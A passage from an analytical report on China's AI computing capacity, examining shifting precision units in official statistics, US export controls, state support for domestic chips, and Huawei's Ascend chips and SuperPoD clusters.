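| Mid-2023 | 197 | all computing | MIIT | – |
| March 2025 | 748 | intelligent | MIIT | – |
| June 2025 | 788 | intelligent | MIIT | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | intelligent | MIIT and NDA | FP16 (NDA) |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | intelligent | MIIT | – |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | intelligent | MIIT | FP16 |
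| June 2026 | 2,400 | intelligent | National Institute of Data Development | – |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | intelligent | NDA | FP16 |

The March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The widely quoted growth of 177 percent is the increase from June 2025, when capacity was 788 EFLOPS, to June 2026, and is not measured against the 2023 plan.

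### Why the precision matters

FP32 stores each number in 32 binary digits, or bits, and FP16 uses 16, which is less exact but good enough for most AI work. Shorter formats need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip can process more numbers per second. AI chips also have special units for multiplying grids of low-precision numbers, which add to this speed advantage. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 on those units and about 67 trillion in ordinary FP32. The same chip can therefore add about 15 times as much to a national total if statisticians count in FP16 instead of FP32.

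MIIT did not state a precision in the 2023 plan, but the plan's glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A has a theoretical peak of about 100 PFLOPS in FP64, the 64-bit format scientists use, and about twice that in FP32. Five of them make 1 EFLOPS only in FP32, so MIIT probably meant FP32.

The recent figures use a different scale, FP16. ITHome reported that Xie Cun, head of MIIT's communications bureau, gave the 2,185 EFLOPS as FP16 at a press conference in July 2026. The NDA's annual report on digital development also labels its end-2025 figure FP16, according to Huanqiu. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports that MIIT had announced the same number in January.

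The switch to FP16 seems to have happened around the start of 2025. For the end of 2024, the NDA reported 280 EFLOPS of total computing power, including 90 EFLOPS (32 percent) of intelligent computing. Three months later, MIIT reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing and a 35 percent share of the total. If the 748 EFLOPS and the 35 percent share were on the same scale as the NDA's figures, the national total would have been over 2,100 EFLOPS, and China would have installed seven times its existing intelligent computing capacity in three months. More likely, MIIT measured the 748 EFLOPS in FP16 but calculated the share on the older scale.

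This allows a rough test of whether China met its 2025 target. The step from 90 to 748 suggests that the new scale gives figures about eight times as high, or somewhat less if some of the increase was real growth. Dividing 1,590 by eight gives about 200 EFLOPS on the old scale, nearly double the implied target. Dividing by 15, the H100's ratio, gives 106, which only just meets the target. China therefore probably reached its target for intelligent computing, but most of the apparent fifteenfold overshoot comes from the change of unit. Total computing power was also ahead of schedule at the end of 2024, at 280 EFLOPS against a target of 260.

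The three kinds of computing are hard to add up because they can be measured at different levels of numerical precision. Shenzhen's targets for 2025 were 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose computing in FP32, 25 of intelligent computing in FP16 and 2 of supercomputing in FP64, Shenzhen Daily reported. The national formula would add these up to 41, but that sum has no clear meaning.

### Who counts what

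The agencies publish different figures under the same label. Hu Jianbo, who directs the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 215 EFLOPS, or 10 percent, more than MIIT's figure for the same date. The gap is more than twice what the plan once implied for the whole country, though the plan's figure was on the old scale. Both series start from 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, so growth over the half-year was 51 percent on Hu's numbers and 37 percent on MIIT's. The most likely cause of the discrepancy is that different facilities report to each agency.

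Officials also count computing power that they cannot observe directly. The national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS that the NDA reported for July, or 59 percent (高 and 向, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, 2026). The figure for the rest presumably relies on reports from companies and local governments, which have reasons to report high numbers. At the end of 2025, the platform could allocate only 110 EFLOPS, about 7 percent of the national total at the time (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026).

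Local totals are hard to reconcile with the national one. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That is 4 percent of the national figure, although Jiangsu ranked second on the composite computing index. Qingyang, a remote city, reported 100 EFLOPS for the same year. Jiangsu may still count in FP32 or leave out some private data centres, so a ranking based on these figures could easily be wrong.

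MIIT uses one method throughout its regional breakdown. In June 2026, four years into the East Data, West Computing programme, the east still had 55.9 percent of China's intelligent computing (AI) capacity, the west 32.6 percent, the centre 10.6 percent and the north-east 0.9 percent.

Intelligent computing power rose by only 5 percent between March and June 2025, then doubled in the next six months. The number of standard racks also rose in those six months, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million, so much of the increase was probably real. But a 27 percent increase in racks does not by itself explain a doubling of computing power. The new racks may hold much faster chips, or more facilities may have started to report.

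### How many chips is 2,185 EFLOPS?

Dividing the official total by the peak speed of an H100 gives a more tangible number:

$$\frac{2{,}185 \times 10^{18}}{989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.2\ \text{million H100s}$$

This assumes that MIIT adds up the makers' peak FP16 ratings for AI chips, and that those ratings are "dense", meaning that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice as high, for when the chip can skip certain zeros. If every facility reported sparse speeds, the same total would equal only 1.1 million H100s. Hu's figure of 2,400 EFLOPS would equal 2.4 million H100s if the speeds are dense.

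The number of physical chips is almost certainly higher than 2.2 million, because many are slower than an H100. If they were all A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, there would be 7 million. They would be less useful than 2.2 million H100s for training one large model, because the work would have to cross many more connections between chips. The conversion also leaves out memory and software, which affect how much of the rated speed a customer gets.

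Electricity demand provides a rough check on the official total. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip. China's largest facilities had an average PUE of 1.34 at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 2.2 million H100s would need 3.8 GW, and seven million A100s roughly 7.6 GW. Both are below the 24 GW or so that Everlyn and colleagues found for all of China's data centres, so the official total is physically plausible, though not necessarily accurate.

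### Independent estimates and China's share of the world

Outside researchers mostly base their estimates on chip sales or known data centres. IDC, a market research firm that tracks server sales, forecast in early 2025 that China would have 1,037 EFLOPS of intelligent computing that year and 2,782 by 2028. The official figure for 2025 was 53 percent above the forecast. China may have built capacity faster than IDC expected, or officials may count equipment that IDC does not.

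Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing capacity. It based the estimate on chip makers' revenue, company disclosures and price estimates. China's official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 converts to 1.6 million H100s, at most about 11 percent of that total. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counted chips sold by the major designers, while Chinese officials count installed capacity.

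In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had around 75 percent of their total performance and China 15 percent. The data covered only an estimated 10–20 percent of world capacity, and Chinese owners have become more secretive since the export controls, so the figure for China could be too low. The estimate is also old, dating from March 2025. Still, two different methods put China's share between a tenth and a sixth of the world total. That is compatible with the official claim that China ranks second, but the ranking doesn't show how far ahead the United States is.

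### The targets for 2030

MIIT's September 2026 plan for the information and communications sector sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) lists it among 13 main indicators. The plan no longer sets a target for total computing power. MIIT's text does not specify the numerical precision of the new target, but its 2025 baseline of 1,590 EFLOPS is the NDA's FP16 figure, so the target is presumably also in FP16. If it refers to dense throughput, the target is equivalent to 9.9 million H100s.

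Guo Liang, an engineer at CAICT, told People's Daily that the planners had set a high target to meet the long-term needs of AI companies, and had also considered technological competition and security. But the target is fairly cautious compared with recent growth. To meet it, total capacity has to grow by about 40 percent a year from June 2026, after growing by 177 percent in the year before. At the pace MIIT reported for the first half of 2026, China would reach the target in late 2028. The planners may expect chips to remain scarce, or may want a target they are sure to reach.

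The other targets are to raise advanced storage from 540 to 1,700 EB and to cut the PUE of new large facilities from 1.25 to below 1.2. MIIT also calls for clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips and more work to make facilities compatible with Chinese chips. But none of the 13 indicators covers utilisation or the share of Chinese hardware.

The plan's 3.8 trillion yuan of investment is barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years, yet intelligent computing capacity is supposed to grow sixfold. Some money can move from 5G masts to AI, and each yuan should buy more computing as chips improve. Even so, the planners are counting on a large fall in the cost of computing power, and that fall will depend on the chips China can buy or make.

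## Huawei Ascend and the replacement of American chips

The US government limits which AI chips American companies can sell to China, and the Chinese government discourages its own companies from buying some of those still allowed. The main replacement is Ascend, a family of AI chips from the telecoms company Huawei.

### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of chipmaking machines. Licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made advanced logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, were likely to be refused, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS tightened the rules on chips from 17 November 2023 (BIS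 2023). Since then, exporters have also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's offices or subsidiaries abroad. BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026, according to the legal briefing *Enforcement pause has limits*.

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside an AI chip and feeds it data. The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking machine and put 140 more organisations on a trade blacklist. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave the main aims as slowing China's development of advanced AI for military use and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry.

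The Trump administration then loosened one part of the controls. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers and requires an American laboratory to test the chips first. The main limit is a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000:

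$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B300 scores well over 21,000.

Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop them from getting around the controls this way. From 19 November, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, enough for a small business but far too few to train a leading model. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence; otherwise they "face future export restrictions".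 BIS also extended its licensing of chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

Nvidia itself had already started to limit this business. Its sales staff verbally told cloud companies that, under new contracts, at least 51 percent of their services had to go to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report described in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. After the November rule, some sellers refused to supply any cloud company that would rent the chips to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

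### How Beijing creates demand for Chinese chips

The Chinese government has published only some of its measures to favour domestic chips. One published measure is a State Council notice from September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required government buyers to treat Chinese-made products as 20 percent cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids. The notice does not apply to private companies such as Alibaba, which buy many of the country's AI chips.

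Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had banned foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres and told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove them. Both this ban and the draft 2 trillion yuan plan, which would require 80 percent Chinese technology, are known only from press reports.

The guidance against buying Nvidia products was partly public. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator privately told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

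The Financial Times also reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Companies had complained that these chips used more power for the same work. But the subsidy is small compared with the price of the hardware. At the 400 MW site costed earlier, halving a tariff of 0.35 yuan per kWh would save about 1.8 billion yuan over three years, while the H200 systems would cost about 94 billion.

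The state also invests in the suppliers. Company records from May 2024 show that the third national chip fund has 344 billion yuan of registered capital. The fund can invest across the industry, including in chipmaking machines, so this money is not reserved for AI chips.

These measures seem to have limited the effect of the American decision to allow H200 sales to China. By the time Nvidia had permission, Chinese officials were already pushing companies towards domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by The Register. Nvidia has shipped small batches of H200s to China, but they brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in its second fiscal quarter.

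### What Huawei makes

Huawei's current generation of AI chips, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions because answering a question involves two kinds of work. A model first processes the whole prompt, which mostly requires fast arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory. The 950PR is for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. The 950DT has faster memory and is better suited to generating answers.

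Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the 950PR's speed as 1 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format in which chips typically run about twice as fast as in FP16. The 950DT appears to have the same speed, since Converge Digest reports 524 EFLOPS for a planned cluster of over 520,000 of these chips, or about 1 PFLOPS per chip.

| Chip | Year available | Peak FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
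| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2027 (planned) | about 2 | – |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | about 4 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4.5 | 8 |

These are the makers' peak figures, and those for future chips are promises. The 950DT has half the H200's arithmetic speed but more than 80 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it should come closest to the H200 when generating answers. The 960DT would match the H200's arithmetic speed three years after the H200 came out, and the H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, which came out in 2022.

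Huawei has accelerated this schedule. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reported that the Ascend 960 would arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two chips. The 960DT, for training models and generating answers, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Both may still be scarce at launch, as *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that Huawei also admitted supply could not keep up.

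### Making up for weaker chips

In an ordinary AI cluster, fast links connect the chips inside each server, which often holds eight, and a slower network connects the servers. If a model is too large for one server, the chips running it spend more time waiting for each other's results. Huawei's SuperPoD extends the fast links to thousands of chips through UnifiedBus, the company's own connection system. Huawei describes the result as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines" and presents it as a way to meet demand with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China.

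The Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips. It fills 128 racks and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to TahawulTech's *Huawei details Global AI Computing Roadmap* (2025). dig.watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* relays Huawei's claim of 6.7 times as much computing power and 15 times as much memory. The comparison was with Nvidia's then-forthcoming NVL144, which has 144 processor dies (pieces of silicon). Huawei therefore uses 57 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power:

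$$\frac{8{,}192 / 144}{6.7} \approx 8.5$$

It takes eight or nine Ascend chips to match one of Nvidia's dies. The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because buyers care about the price of the whole system, not the number of chips. But each chip needs its own memory, packaging and connections.

Huawei's earlier CloudMatrix 384 also used much more electricity than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it used almost four times as much for about 1.7 times the computing power, or 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. The Atlas 950 may be more efficient, and China's plentiful electricity makes inefficiency less of a problem than it would be in many countries.

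More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 has a failure every 26 minutes. *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*, a Huawei release carried by AAP, acknowledges that large conventional clusters often suffer from low utilisation and interrupted training, and presents UnifiedBus as the remedy. It does not compare failure rates.

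The 2027 design appears to be smaller than Huawei first planned. In 2025 the company announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS in FP8. Открытые системы reports that the version shown in 2026 links up to 4,096 chips and reaches 8 EFLOPS. That is about the same performance as the Atlas 950, from half as many chips. Huawei may still build the larger machine, or customers may prefer smaller units that they can combine.

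### Factories, memory and software

SuperPoDs help Huawei compensate for slow chips, but not for a shortage of them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Ascend chips without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits elsewhere. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies these machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints a fine layer in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce defects. For example, if 30 extra steps each ruined 1 percent of the chips, only 74 percent would survive.

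Memory is the second constraint. The three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. American controls have cut Chinese chipmakers off from these companies' latest AI memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first AI chip to use memory of its own design, but Huawei has published few details of how much it can produce. It also still needs a factory that can stack the memory reliably and in volume.

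Outside estimates of Ascend production vary widely:

- **June 2025.** Jeffrey Kessler, who was then in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.
- **September 2025.** Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. A 910C contains two dies.
- **December 2025.** Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

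Kessler and McGuire both support strict controls, and Bloomberg's numbers were for Huawei's planned output, not its actual output. All three estimates predate mass production of the 950DT. Still, Bloomberg's higher figure of 1.6 million dies suggests roughly how much of China's new capacity Huawei could supply. At about 0.4 PFLOPS per die in FP16, they would add 640 EFLOPS in a year, or 320 in six months. MIIT reported an increase of 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. If Huawei met its plan in full and at an even pace, it would supply slightly more than half of this increase. The rest would come from other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips or changes in reporting.

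Huawei's statements also point to a shortage. According to ServerNews, Eric Xu, who has served as the company's rotating chairman, said it could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed tight supplies of components. Huawei would be unlikely to raise the price that much if it had chips to spare and wanted to take customers from Nvidia.

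Other Chinese companies can fill part of the gap. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Biren all sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports Biren's claims that its next chip, the BR20X, performs as well as an H200 and that leading customers are testing it. But Chinese chip designers compete for much the same advanced factory capacity and memory, so adding more designers does not increase supply proportionally.

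Software is becoming less of an obstacle. For years, developers tuned their AI software to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Moving to Ascend meant rewriting the parts that depended on CUDA and then finding out why the new version ran slowly. Huawei's chip-design subsidiary HiSilicon told The Register that leading AI labs depended on CUDA much less than they had two years earlier. HiSilicon has an interest in saying this, but the experience of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, supports part of the claim.

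### DeepSeek as a test case

The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At their rated speed, these would provide 160 EFLOPS in FP8, about as much as 80,000 H200s. The site is intended for inference, which means running DeepSeek's models for users.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its inference software, for anyone to download. It works on the Ascend 950 and recent Nvidia chips. Chu reports that DeepSeek already uses it on Ascend to serve its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of customers. Smaller companies can now reuse code that DeepSeek has tested in a working service, although the public release supports only that model.

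DeepSeek also said that each Ascend card earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, even at off-peak prices. If 160,000 cards earned that much all year, revenue would be about 165 billion yuan. According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley forecasts that the entire Chinese market will reach 646 billion yuan by 2030. The hourly figure, which is revenue rather than profit, therefore probably describes a busy machine and should not be taken as a forecast.

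DeepSeek has shown that Ascend can run a commercial AI service, but The Straits Times reports that it and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models. Faults can do more damage in training because all the chips in a large run work on the same model. One fault can stop the whole job, and a software error can spoil weeks of work. During inference, a company can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects only some users.

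### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls can point to the shortage. Chinese labs still want Nvidia chips and have gone to great lengths to get them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. American prosecutors have charged Super Micro employees with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to Stan. After the November rule, thousands of B300s went on sale, many of them originally intended for data centres serving Chinese companies. B300 rental prices fell by about 7 percent in the month to 26 November, though that month began before the rule took effect. Chinese companies would probably not have needed so many Nvidia chips abroad if Ascend were already a full substitute.

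Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Xu told reporters that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but conceded that reliable figures for Nvidia's share are hard to find. He also said that Chinese chips were slower than imported ones but that their supply was guaranteed. A buyer who has seen Washington ban the H20, allow it again and then change the rules for the H200 may well accept a slower chip to get a guaranteed supply. Sales to such buyers fund the next chip and give engineers a reason to fix the software.

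Huawei's sales claim is less decisive than it sounds. The company could overtake Nvidia simply because Nvidia's sales in China collapsed, and Xu's comparison does not appear to cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or buy from smugglers. Critics also have to explain how much of the push for self-reliance would have happened without the controls, since Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before they began.

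Supporters find it harder to explain why Chinese companies have bought so few H200s since Washington began to license them. Beijing is now choosing to accept some of the shortage in computing power to protect the market for Huawei and its domestic competitors.

The two positions are largely compatible because the controls affect both demand and supply. Restrictions on finished chips push Chinese buyers towards Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the controls have sped up Chinese software development and chip design but still limit the total computing power available to Chinese AI companies. BIS has therefore been more successful in its first aim, slowing China's AI, than in its second, preventing a Chinese chip industry from developing. If SMIC and the memory makers greatly increase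 their output, the controls will also do less to slow China's AI, and Huawei will already have the customers and the software.
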